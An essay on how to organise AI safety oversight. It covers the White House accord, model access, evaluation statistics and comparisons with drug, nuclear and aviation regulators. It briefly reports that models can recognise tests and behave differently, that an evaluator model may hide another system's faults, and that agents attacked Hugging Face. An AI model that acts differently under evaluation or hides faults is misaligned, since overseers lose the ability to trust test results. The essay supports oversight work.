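On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

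The auditor has to assess whether the company's controls work as intended. Since the company decides what it intends, an auditor could truthfully approve weak controls that worked as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. The accord is also voluntary. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and spoke of "tremendous self-policing".

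The companies had not fully carried out the accord by December. At a meeting with the administration on 3 December, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The auditors are therefore due to be hired a month before the standards they will need are due. OpenAI counts its November agreements towards the accord, so it at least has evaluators in place.

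Hassabis had hoped his standards body would be running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Like his plan, the accord relies on industry money, but it omits the federal supervisor he proposed. Companies choose their own auditors and negotiate the terms, and no public body has to approve the auditors or the terms.

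A licensing law could change that by requiring minimum access, a right to publish and a ban on other business with the company. The licensing office would have to check that the auditors kept to those terms and that their tests were any good. For that it would need people who could repeat some of the tests, and it would have to recruit them from the same small pool. So a government that relied on private evaluators would still need its own technical institute, although probably a smaller one than if it did all the testing.

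## Whether AI development works like ordinary science

Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), found that academic researchers wrote 68% of AI papers in 2024 but built only one of 95 notable new AI models on their own in 2025. Companies built 87. These figures are a reason not to apply the argument from networked science directly to AI. The co-authorship studies followed published papers, whereas a safety institute deals mainly with commercial products that few outsiders can examine before they go on sale.

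### A few companies build the leading models

OpenAI released 19 of the notable models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The United States accounted for 50, China for 30 and South Korea for five. Researchers pick the notable models by hand, so the exact numbers matter less than how concentrated the models are in a few companies and countries.

Training a leading AI model takes an enormous amount of computing, but catching up with one can take much less. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 needed about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released less than seven months later, scored about the same on Epoch's overall index of capability but needed only about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly one eighty-sixth as many. Epoch labels the Grok estimate speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, Kimi K2.5 needed less than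 an eighth of the computing that Grok 4 did.

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026). These figures exclude Chinese state funds, so the real gap is probably smaller.

In most sciences, a laboratory that doubts a result can repeat the experiment. A university or safety institute that doubts a company's claims about its newest model can't afford to train another one, so it has to ask the company for access to the original. Only a few companies receive such requests, most of them American or Chinese. This strengthens the case for each country having a single point of contact.

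### Companies keep their methods and models to themselves

Developers released 80 of the 95 models without the training code, and made the code fully open source for only four. In 2020 the two groups were about equal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer say how large some of their biggest models are or how much data they trained them on. Lynch reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much AI companies disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in a year.

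The most common form of release was an API, a connection through which customers send requests to a model on the developer's computers. The developer can alter or withdraw a model that outsiders are testing this way, whereas no company controls the galaxies that astrophysicists study. Access before release is even less reliable. Nguyen and colleagues describe how companies grant it at their own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. The UK institute lost this access for 17 days in autumn 2026, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

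This weakens the mechanism supposed to drive the co-authorship network, in which researchers with good reputations attract partners. A good reputation may also help an evaluator gain a company's cooperation, but the company has a reason to avoid someone known for finding embarrassing faults. Access to an unreleased model therefore requires a contract or a law, and a public body can get either more easily than a loose group of professors can.

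### Models change faster than journals publish

By Epoch's dates, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, with four releases in between, an average of one new model every seven weeks. If a university team had tested GPT-5.2 on the day it came out in December, and a journal had taken six months to review and publish the results, OpenAI would have released three successors before publication. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4, released in 2023, still holds the record for the longest time at the top of the index.

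AI researchers avoid some of the delay by posting papers online before review, as they did with about 62,500 papers in 2024. But even a paper posted the morning after a model's release comes too late to affect that release. To influence a release, testers need the model in advance, with tests written and staff already hired. A standing team can meet these conditions much more easily than a project that has to apply for a grant.

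### Some findings are dangerous to publish

Firefox is open source, so its developers can publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Publishing fixes early was fairly safe when only a skilled person could exploit them, but it became much riskier once a model could do the work cheaply.

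An evaluator faces the same problem when a test succeeds, as in the imagined biological-weapons test. The published version has to leave out the details, so other scientists cannot fully check the result. The only remedy is to let a second trusted team repeat the test in private.

Most AI research carries no such danger, so this is a reason to restrict particular findings and not the whole subject.

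### AI does some of the research

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AISI found that models' success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour had risen from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. Models also did better than experts with PhDs at troubleshooting laboratory work. The Hugging Face investigators relied on a model for most of their analysis.

An AI company can use its best model for months before outsiders can, and may never sell it, whereas a microscope maker sells its best microscope to anyone who can pay. If such models speed up research a lot, evaluators without them will fall further behind the people they are supposed to check. An institute therefore needs access to strong models as research tools as well as objects of study, and the computing power to run them.

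It also needs models from more than one developer, because a model may share the faults of the system it is examining or try to hide them. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and run, are useful because no company can switch them off. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during an attack by OpenAI's agents.

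### What AI shares with networked science

Even so, a great deal of AI research is open. The number of AI papers rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024. Published methods can also be very good. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection and cleaning of its training data. On GitHub, a site for sharing code, the American share of the more popular AI projects fell from nearly 80% in 2011 to 32% in 2025.

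Researchers also move between companies, universities and governments, and take unpublished knowledge with them. The UK institute's staff include senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. But the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, mostly in the last year or so. An American institute can therefore rely less on recruits from abroad, while institutes elsewhere may find it easier to keep their staff.

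Evaluators also share software. The UK institute wrote Inspect, an open-source framework for building and running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. With a common framework, a team in Tokyo can send the code for a test to a team in London, which can run it on a model that the Tokyo team is not allowed to see.

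Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, says that the Inspect software would survive if a government closed or redirected the institute that wrote it. But the software cannot make a company hand over a model or act on test results, so it preserves only part of an institute's work.

Open-weight models are the closest AI comes to an ordinary object of scientific study, because researchers in any country can test the same model, examine its internals and repeat each other's work years later. The UK institute has a team whose research partly depends on access to weights. But a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release, and users can remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring. The White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly does not cover open models, even though these are the models for which a warning after release is least useful.

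### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are some months behind closed ones, though the size of the gap depends on the measure. If they were as good, evaluators would need privileged access much less.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, across many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, July 2026 | Two open-weight models on the UK institute's own hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
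| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability only | 6 to 7 months |

The first two figures look similar but measure different things. Epoch's index combines results from many benchmarks, while AISI tested only hacking, in two ways. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. It also attacked simulated computer networks, including one that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through in 32 steps. In the network tests, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. So the lag was longer when the model had to sustain an attack by itself, although AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than short tasks.

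The two organisations also measure time differently. AISI compares the release dates of two models of similar ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch finds the best open model available and the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that model.

For example, suppose a company releases closed model A on 1 January and a clearly better model B on 1 March. On 1 June someone releases an open model that equals A. AISI's method gives a lag of five months, from January to June. Epoch's method gives three months on 1 June, because the frontier stayed at A's level until B's release in March. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. If one appears on 1 August, the lag has by then reached five months, and its average over the two months is about four.

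Epoch also uses a lenient test for catching up, which an open model passes if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. If Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months.

Both of Epoch's general figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and leading companies do not always release their best models. The gap in cyber ability had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025, but AISI warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. Epoch's October figure is consistent with that warning, though the two organisations' methods differ too much to show that the gap has widened again.

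Early access therefore gives an institute a lead of roughly half a year. During that time it can test abilities that outsiders cannot yet reproduce, and warn the people who defend hospitals and banks. After that, a university can often study comparable abilities on its own computers.

### Why the tests are immature

Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. One reason is that models improve until the tests are too easy for them. Lynch reports that AI agents solved 93% of problems in a measure of cybersecurity skill, up from 15% in 2024. When several models get nearly everything right, the benchmark is saturated, and evaluators can no longer use it to judge which model is better or how much more any of them could do. They then have to write harder tasks, which makes it difficult to compare new models with old ones. AISI has 96 short hacking tasks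 but used 70 of them in its study of open models so that it could make historical comparisons.

Evaluators also often leave out how uncertain their results are. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, and the tasks are a random sample of those that matter, the standard error of that share is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model solves half of 70 tasks, its score has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so its true success rate probably lies between 38% and 62%. Only eight of AISI's 70 tasks are at expert level. If a model solves four of those, the standard error is about 18 points, and its true rate could be roughly 15% to 85%. More attempts at the same eight tasks would reduce the effect of luck, but would not show how well the model would do on other expert tasks.

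Some evaluators publish their uncertainty. Epoch gives a range for its index scores, and CAISI (the US centre) put standard errors on some of its charts for GLM-5.2. Companies' safety tests are much harder to compare because, according to AI Index findings reported by AI News, companies rarely publish results on a common set of benchmarks.

Rost points out that a test can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Suppose a model fails at a dangerous task 100 times in a row. If its true success rate were 3%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. Testers therefore could not confidently rule out a rate of 3%, and at that rate 1,000 attempts by the public would produce about 30 successes. The calculation also assumes that the model performed as well as it could. Rost cites research in which models recognised tests with up to 80%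 accuracy, and a model that detects a test may behave differently.

Finally, the model that people use may no longer be the one that testers examined. GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at hacking when AISI tested it, but Kimi K3 soon overtook it, and by October GLM-5.3 led Epoch's cyber index. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single model at a single time, and describing early results as provisional. This is sensible, but it requires continued access after release.

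### Many methods, few testers

When nobody knows which test is best, it helps to have several teams trying different ones. But the need for secrecy is a reason to have fewer teams, because each extra one adds to the risk of a leak.

Suppose each team has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability and a 2% chance of leaking something important. With three independent teams, the chance that all of them miss the ability falls to 2.7%, while the chance of at least one leak rises to about 6%. With ten teams, a miss is almost impossible, but the chance of a leak is about 18%. These numbers are invented, but the second and third teams are worth far more than the tenth for a wide range of values.

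The gain from having several teams depends on their making different mistakes. Three institutes that run the same flawed test will all miss the same danger, and a bug in Inspect, the software that runs the tests, could affect everyone who uses it. Institutes should still share the software, but write some of the tests separately.

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI independently tested GLM-5.2. AISI found that it was the most capable open model at hacking. CAISI found that it probably was, but that it remained well behind the strongest closed American models. Both institutes could test it easily because its weights were public. They later tested Kimi K3 together, using a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, according to The Decoder. A joint test is a weaker check than two separate ones because it gives only one result. But the Kimi K3 test does show that a university can supply a test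 without employing the people who run it.

The same arrangement could work for secret models. Many outsiders would write tests, and two or three trusted teams would run them. The outsiders would need to see some results, including what went wrong, to improve their tests. The trusted teams would also have to keep some tests hidden from developers, as in Hassabis's plan.

### Which functions need access

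The argument from networked science holds for only some of the seven functions. Most of the seven include some work that anyone competent can do and some that requires a company's cooperation, a security clearance or legal powers.

| Function | Can work like open science | Depends on privileged access |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Writing most tests; testing open-weight models and products already on sale | Testing unreleased models, or versions without safeguards |
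| Research | Improving test methods; studying how open-weight models work | Finding out how a closed model's training produced a behaviour |
| Standards | Agreeing on test formats, statistics and reporting | Setting thresholds that rest on classified knowledge |
| Incident investigation | Counting and comparing public reports | Examining logs and internal models, and questioning staff |
| Information sharing | Publishing general findings and software | Passing on unfixed flaws and secret results |
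| Advice to government | Explaining trends and published evidence | Warning about a particular model before release |
| Licensing and enforcement | Publishing and criticising the rules | Applying them to a company |

Standards are the best candidate for a broad network, because most of the work is getting people to agree on methods they can all inspect. Research is the next best, especially now that open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones. Incident investigation is less suited to a network, because usually only the company has the records needed to explain an incident. The public AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, but these counts don't show why the incidents happened.

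Evaluation is the hardest function to place because outside researchers and an institute with privileged access to models depend on each other. Outsiders will write poor tests if they never learn how the newest models behave, and the institute will run out of ideas if it never shows its methods to anyone. A government that gives a small team privileged access should therefore require it to publish its methods and whatever results it safely can, and should give its staff time to work with outsiders.

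## What other technology regulators show

Like AI companies, companies that make medicines, reactors and aircraft know more about their products than any government does. Governments have had decades to work out how to get that information and which public body should act on it. The six arrangements below differ in who is responsible for each function, what compels companies to cooperate, who pays, and how each body works with its counterparts abroad. Four are American, and the other two connect public bodies in many countries.

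### One agency for medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes close to a pure single-agency model. Since 1938, companies have had to show the FDA that a new medicine is safe before selling it, and since 1962 they have also had to show that it works. The company runs the trials at its own expense and sends the FDA the data. FDA staff then check the analysis, inspect factories and decide whether to approve the medicine. A company that refuses to cooperate cannot sell the medicine in the United States.

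The FDA performs nearly all the functions. Its *Financial Report to Congress* lists the work that company fees may fund, including writing product standards, reviewing trial plans and applications, inspecting factories, researching better ways to review medicines, and collecting reports of side effects after a medicine goes on sale. Taxpayers fund most policing of medicines already on the market, because fees cannot be used for it.

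Drug companies began paying the FDA review fees under a 1992 law. In the year to September 2025, the fees covered 77% of the cost of the FDA's review of medicines, or $1.36 billion out of $1.76 billion. The fee for an application with new clinical data is now about $4.6 million, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*.

The law separates the FDA's fee income from its decisions on individual medicines, which reduces the risk that getting three-quarters of its money from the industry will compromise it. A formula sets the total to be raised and the FDA sets its fees to match, so approving more medicines does not increase its income. The FDA pools the money and aims to raise 80% from annual charges on medicines already approved. It can use the fees only if the government also spends at least as much on reviews as in 1997, adjusted for inflation.

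The industry has more influence over the terms of the whole programme. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates deadlines and other commitments with companies. The current law expires in September 2027. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, says that thousands of reviewers were at risk of layoff notices as past renewal deadlines approached. BIO wants the fees renewed, but the danger is real. In September 2025 the FDA had reserves for only about eleven and a half weeks. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *PDUFA VIII* that the proposed terms for 2028 to 2032 keep the same performance goals for reviewing new medicines.

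Fees have not solved recruitment either. By the end of September 2025, the FDA's main drug centre had filled only one of four reviewer posts it had created to handle a growing workload.

The FDA shares confidential information with its European counterpart, accepts applications in the same international format, and often relies on European inspectors' reports about factories, but each agency makes its own decisions.

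The fee rules are a working precedent for paying AI examiners from a levy on all developers. Approval before sale would be much harder to copy. A medicine is still the same substance ten years after its trial, while a developer might alter an AI model a month after its approval. The company and the FDA can also agree before a trial starts on what to measure, in which patients, and what would count as success. Nobody has agreed on anything similar for frontier models.

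*Certified Safe* (2024) argues for approval regulation of frontier AI but lists several measures that governments should pursue first. It also notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 AI-enabled medical devices by May 2024. But the FDA can test each of those devices against its medical purpose, whereas a frontier model has no single purpose.

### Taking promotion away from the regulator

*Governing Legislation*, a guide by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that from 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons, developed civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. During the 1960s critics increasingly complained that its rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment were too lax. By 1974, according to the NRC's own history, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. The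 supporters probably had a practical reason, since a reactor is easier to defend to its neighbours if someone other than its promoter has judged it safe.

President Ford signed the law that broke up the commission on 11 October 1974. The NRC and a new energy research agency opened on the same day the following January (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The research agency took over both the weapons and the civilian development work, and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC took over safety standards, licensing, inspection and enforcement, and had its own research office. Congress therefore separated regulation from promotion but kept the regulatory functions together in a single agency.

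Nobody may build or run a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors work permanently at the operating plants. Licence holders' fees cover most of the commission's budget. The commission exchanges safety information with foreign regulators, but they license the plants in their own countries.

It is hard to say how much safer the split made reactors. The NRC (2014) has credited it with "ensuring credible oversight", though the NRC was itself created by the split. Conflict of interest was one motive, but the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) describes the bill as a way to "promote more efficient management".

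In 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that the NRC, with its organisation and staff at the time, could not provide an acceptable level of safety. Removing a conflict of interest evidently does not ensure that a regulator has good staff or sensible priorities.

AI safety institutes often sit close to people whose job is to promote AI, as the UK institute does in the science ministry and the US centre does in the Commerce Department. This conflict of interest is fairly mild as long as the institutes only advise, because it would mostly tempt them to tone down or withhold findings. It would become serious if the same ministry had to decide whether a profitable model could go on sale, so a government that wants to add regulatory powers should put them outside the ministry that promotes AI.

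The old commission's conflict of interest was more direct than most in AI because the commission developed the technology itself, whereas private companies develop nearly all frontier models. But a minister seeking investment from those companies has a similar reason to regulate them lightly. Legislators can also make promotion part of a separate regulator's job again. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 gave the NRC new tools to strengthen its workforce, and also required it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit civilian nuclear power.

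### Letting manufacturers certify their aircraft

An American company cannot put a new airliner into service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. The FAA sets the standards and can demand tests, but the law lets it delegate much of the checking to qualified people outside government, including the manufacturer's own employees. Delegation allowed an agency with limited staff to use the engineers who knew the aircraft best. Boeing paid the employees who acted on the FAA's behalf there, while taxes, mostly on air travel, pay for the FAA itself.

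Boeing certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself, according to figures cited by Brundage and colleagues. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA reported undue pressure from managers, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development. An international panel convened by the FAA reported in 2019 that FAA staff had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing had certified it properly. In 2020 the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA, that its representatives had conflicts of interest, and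 that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour.

These failures happened in an industry with a numerical safety target, which AI lacks. A failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate the rate from the parts. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. If one faulty sensor is enough to cause a disaster, the rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 10,000 times too high. If two sensors have to fail independently in the same hour, the rate is:

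10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

That is once in ten billion hours, which meets the target.

MCAS, Boeing's flight-control software, used one sensor at a time. It passed certification because Boeing classed a failure as less than catastrophic, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The safety calculation depended on that assumption. AI developers make similar assumptions when they rely on users or monitoring software to catch a model's mistakes, and they also lack the failure rates for a model's parts that they would need to start such a calculation.

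A 2020 law limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers. It kept delegation, which is reasonable because the FAA could not check every part. Before then, the FAA had too few people who could tell which parts the agency should check itself and notice when one of those parts had changed.

Brundage and colleagues think the Boeing case supports their proposal for independent private auditors. It is better evidence for independence than for private auditors, because an auditor paid by a developer is more independent than a Boeing employee was, but not fully independent.

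Foreign aviation authorities usually accept a certificate from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) after a limited check of their own. But after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, China, the EU and others grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, and the European regulator carried out its own review before letting it fly again. An AI institute that accepts a foreign institute's test results would also risk relying on a flawed assessment, and would need enough expertise to know when to repeat the test.

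### Investigators who cannot give orders

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot make anyone act on what it finds. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes how NTSB investigators can travel to the site, see all the flight logs and maintenance records, and interview the staff involved. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then decides whether to issue new rules, and it must respond to the NTSB's recommendations but can reject them. Congress funds the board, so its investigators don't depend on the airlines' money or goodwill.

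Until 1975 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, had ties to the Department of Transportation. That department also contains the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation. Congress then made the NTSB fully independent, because accident investigators may need to question the regulator's own decisions. In September 2019, after the 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB criticised the assumptions about pilots that Boeing had made and the FAA had accepted.

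Aviation also separates investigation from blame. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) explains that EU law forbids using information from a major aviation investigation to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. This gives witnesses less reason to keep quiet. The paper also notes that most investigations are far more routine. Airlines and hospitals carry out hundreds or thousands of their own each year, usually in days or weeks, while national investigations take months or years.

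When an airliner crashes, international rules put the country where it crashed in charge of the investigation and allow the country that built the plane to send a representative. American investigators therefore took part in the Indonesian and Ethiopian inquiries into the 737 MAX crashes.

AI has no comparable body. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that AI incident databases cover many industries at once and lack aviation's system of investigation. More reports would not make up for the lack of investigation. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting information about incidents does not in itself reduce risk. It describes an attempt to use language models to infer the causes of incidents from reports, but a model cannot recover facts that the reports leave out.

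The Hugging Face investigators depended on what OpenAI had kept and chose to show them. By contrast, the law requires airliners to carry flight recorders and their operators to preserve wreckage until investigators release it. An investigator of AI incidents would need similar rules, such as a duty to keep logs and a copy of any model involved. Even then, the cause might remain unclear. Investigators can often tell from wreckage which part broke, but researchers can't yet trace most of a model's behaviour to a particular part.

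*AI threats to national security* proposes an incident agency with more power than the NTSB, one that could both investigate incidents and order AI companies to change their safety and security measures. This would be quicker than issuing recommendations, and it is appealing while there is no AI regulator to receive them. But when the agency investigated the next incident, it would have a reason to defend its earlier orders, and company employees would have a reason to tell it less.

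### One European decision from many national experts

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is a working example of the networked-functions model. It has its own staff, but experts from national medicines authorities write the scientific assessments. Suppose a company wants to sell a new cancer drug throughout the EU. EU law requires it to use the following procedure:

1. The company sends one application to the EMA. The EMA's committee for human medicines, which has a member from every EU country, has by then chosen two of its members to lead the assessment, say a Swede and a Spaniard.
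2. The Swedish team studies the trial data and writes its report by about day 80. The Spanish team examines the evidence too, so that it can challenge the Swedes' conclusions.
3. By day 120 the committee agrees on a list of questions. The clock then stops until the company has answered them.
4. The two teams assess the answers, and by day 180 the committee raises any remaining objections.
5. By day 210 the committee gives its opinion, by majority vote if members disagree.
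6. The European Commission normally makes the binding decision within another 67 days.

If the company takes 90 days to answer questions, the whole process can last 210 + 90 + 67 = 367 days, or about a year. The company pays the EMA, which passes part of the money to the authorities whose experts did the work. National authorities also inspect factories and police the market.

The procedure avoids several of the usual problems of a network. One office manages the timetable, and everyone knows in advance who leads, who checks and how to settle a disagreement. The Commission is responsible for the decision, so the company knows whose view counts. The network has also survived the loss of a major member. When Britain left the EU, the EMA reassigned more than 370 medicines from British experts to colleagues in other countries.

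This works partly because experts in different countries can read the same file on trials the company has already run, using methods they accept. AI evaluators need to use the model itself, which is much harder to share safely among many national teams. A year is also far too long, because OpenAI, at its recent rate of one new model every seven weeks, would release about seven more in that time. An AI network could still borrow the rules about who leads, who checks and who decides, with a much shorter timetable.

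### Sharing influenza viruses

The World Health Organization (WHO) has coordinated a network for tracking influenza since 1952. Roughly 150 national centres test samples from patients. They send some of the viruses for detailed comparison to about seven collaborating centres, in cities such as Atlanta, London and Melbourne. Twice a year the WHO brings experts together to recommend strains for the next season's vaccines. National and regional regulators then decide which vaccines companies may sell.

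The network assigns work by skill, because many laboratories can identify a common strain but few can assess how well a vaccine would protect against a new one. Governments mostly pay for their own laboratories. No treaty obliges countries to send their routine seasonal samples, but in return they get something few could produce alone.

That exchange broke down in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus. It objected that foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 the WHO's members responded by adopting the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries are expected to share viruses that might cause a pandemic. Manufacturers that use the network contribute money each year, and those that receive the viruses promise vaccines or other help. The WHO signs binding contracts with the manufacturers,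 although the framework itself is not a treaty. The International Health Regulations, which are separate and binding, require countries to report human infections with a new type of influenza.

The flu network's forecasts can be wrong. The main strain changed after its experts made their choice in February 2014, and the American vaccine was only about 19% effective in the winter of 2014–15. But researchers measure the vaccine's effectiveness every winter, so the network finds out when it has chosen badly, whereas an AI institute that clears a model may never learn what its test missed.

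A similar arrangement could work for open-weight models, with many teams running simple tests on each new model and passing the worrying ones to a few laboratories for closer study. It would not work for closed models, because only the developer can supply them, whereas a national centre can get influenza samples from ordinary hospitals.

A voluntary network is also vulnerable if its biggest members leave. In January 2025 the United States, whose centre in Atlanta was one of the network's main laboratories, gave notice that it would leave the WHO.

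### What reviews of the analogies conclude

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, some of which also cover aviation, medicines or finance. Many of them stress how different AI is. Software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, private companies dominate AI development, and there is less agreement about the danger. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful because it can show what will not work for AI and make bold proposals easier to discuss.

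Hatz considers the works on domestic safety regulation quite optimistic. Several call for a single external body with a clear mandate for audits or incident response. Some propose that private auditors check companies' governance and security under public supervision, while public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests. Others propose requiring developers to show that certain risks stay below preset limits, as in nuclear regulation. Doing this for frontier models would require an agreed way to calculate the risk, and none exists.

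Some of this optimism probably comes from the choice of works. Hatz included only works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case, and people who find the comparison worthless are unlikely to write them. Two of the reviewed studies also describe limits of the method, namely that history offers no counterfactuals and that nuclear technology is a single case.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines which parts of the monitoring of medicines, aviation and financial transactions could carry over to AI systems already in use. None of the three closely matches AI, but each has useful parts. Medicines regulators follow a product as people use it, and they can run the reporting system themselves instead of leaving it to the manufacturer. Airlines, aviation regulators and investigators belong to separate institutions. Ansari argues that without that separation, operators tend to suppress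 incident reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

A single oversight body can work alongside a separate investigator, as it does in aviation. The FAA is the only safety regulator, and the NTSB can examine the FAA's mistakes.

### What the arrangements have in common

| Arrangement | Who holds the functions | What compels access | Who pays | Work with counterparts abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
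| FDA | One agency; companies run the trials | No sale without approval | Mostly company fees for reviews, with a minimum of public money | Shares data and inspections; decides alone |
| NRC, after the 1974 split | One regulator; another agency promotes | No reactor without a licence | Mostly licence holders | Exchanges information; each country licenses its own plants |
| FAA | One regulator, which delegates checks to manufacturers | No airliner in service without a certificate | Taxes; manufacturers pay their own certifiers | Others usually accept its certificates |
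| NTSB | Investigation only | Legal right to records and interviews | Congress | Joins foreign investigations |
| EMA | National experts assess, a committee advises, the Commission decides | No EU-wide sale without authorisation | Mostly company fees | National authorities share the work |
| WHO influenza network | National centres collect, a few laboratories analyse, the WHO recommends | Mostly shared benefit, plus some rules and contracts | Governments, with contributions from manufacturers | The network is itself international |

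Regulators of other technologies usually set standards, review evidence and make the final decision within one organisation. The FDA, NRC and FAA each write rules and judge whether a company has met them. The EMA spreads the review over several countries but brings the results to one committee. Companies do most of the testing, such as clinical trials and test flights, while the regulators approve the methods and check the results. AI safety institutes run many tests themselves, partly because the methods are not yet settled. They may be able to leave more of this work to companies once standards improve.

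Governments have tried hardest to separate promotion from regulation. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission and, in 1996, removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's duties. Governments have been less consistent about separating investigation. Aviation has an independent board, but the FDA collects reports of side effects from medicines it approved. An independent investigator seems most useful when the regulator's decision may have contributed to the harm, and when serious accidents are rare enough to study one by one.

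Five of the six arrangements rest on legal duties that companies cannot easily avoid. Makers of medicines and aircraft need permission to sell or operate their products, so they usually hand over their data without further compulsion. The NTSB does not grant such permission, but it has a direct legal right to the records. The influenza network uses far less compulsion because its members are mostly public laboratories that all want the results, but the WHO still needed contracts to secure help from manufacturers.

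Public bodies can therefore often share work by agreement when each of them benefits. They need a law much more when a company may lose money by giving them information. Most AI safety institutes have no more power over companies than the influenza network has, but they need the kind of confidential information that companies give the FDA.

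## What gives an institute access, influence and independence

The UK institute regularly gets confidential models from companies it cannot compel to share them, whereas regulators of medicines and aircraft rely on the law for much the same thing. The US centre also lacks this power and has had far less effect, even though it is much closer to most of the companies. The EU AI Office has the powers that both lack. Comparing the three gives some idea of whether an institute's success depends more on its design or on money, political support and geography.

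An institute needs access to models, influence over what companies and ministers do about its findings, and enough independence to report things they would rather not hear. It can have one of these without the others.

### The UK institute

The institute spends about £66 million a year, according to *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion column in Mint. The government gave it £240 million in 2025, enough for between three and four years at that rate. It has more than 100 technical staff. In May 2024 its London team had about 30 people, and the government was about to open a second office near the American companies, according to City AM's *UK's AI Safety Institute set to open in San Francisco*.

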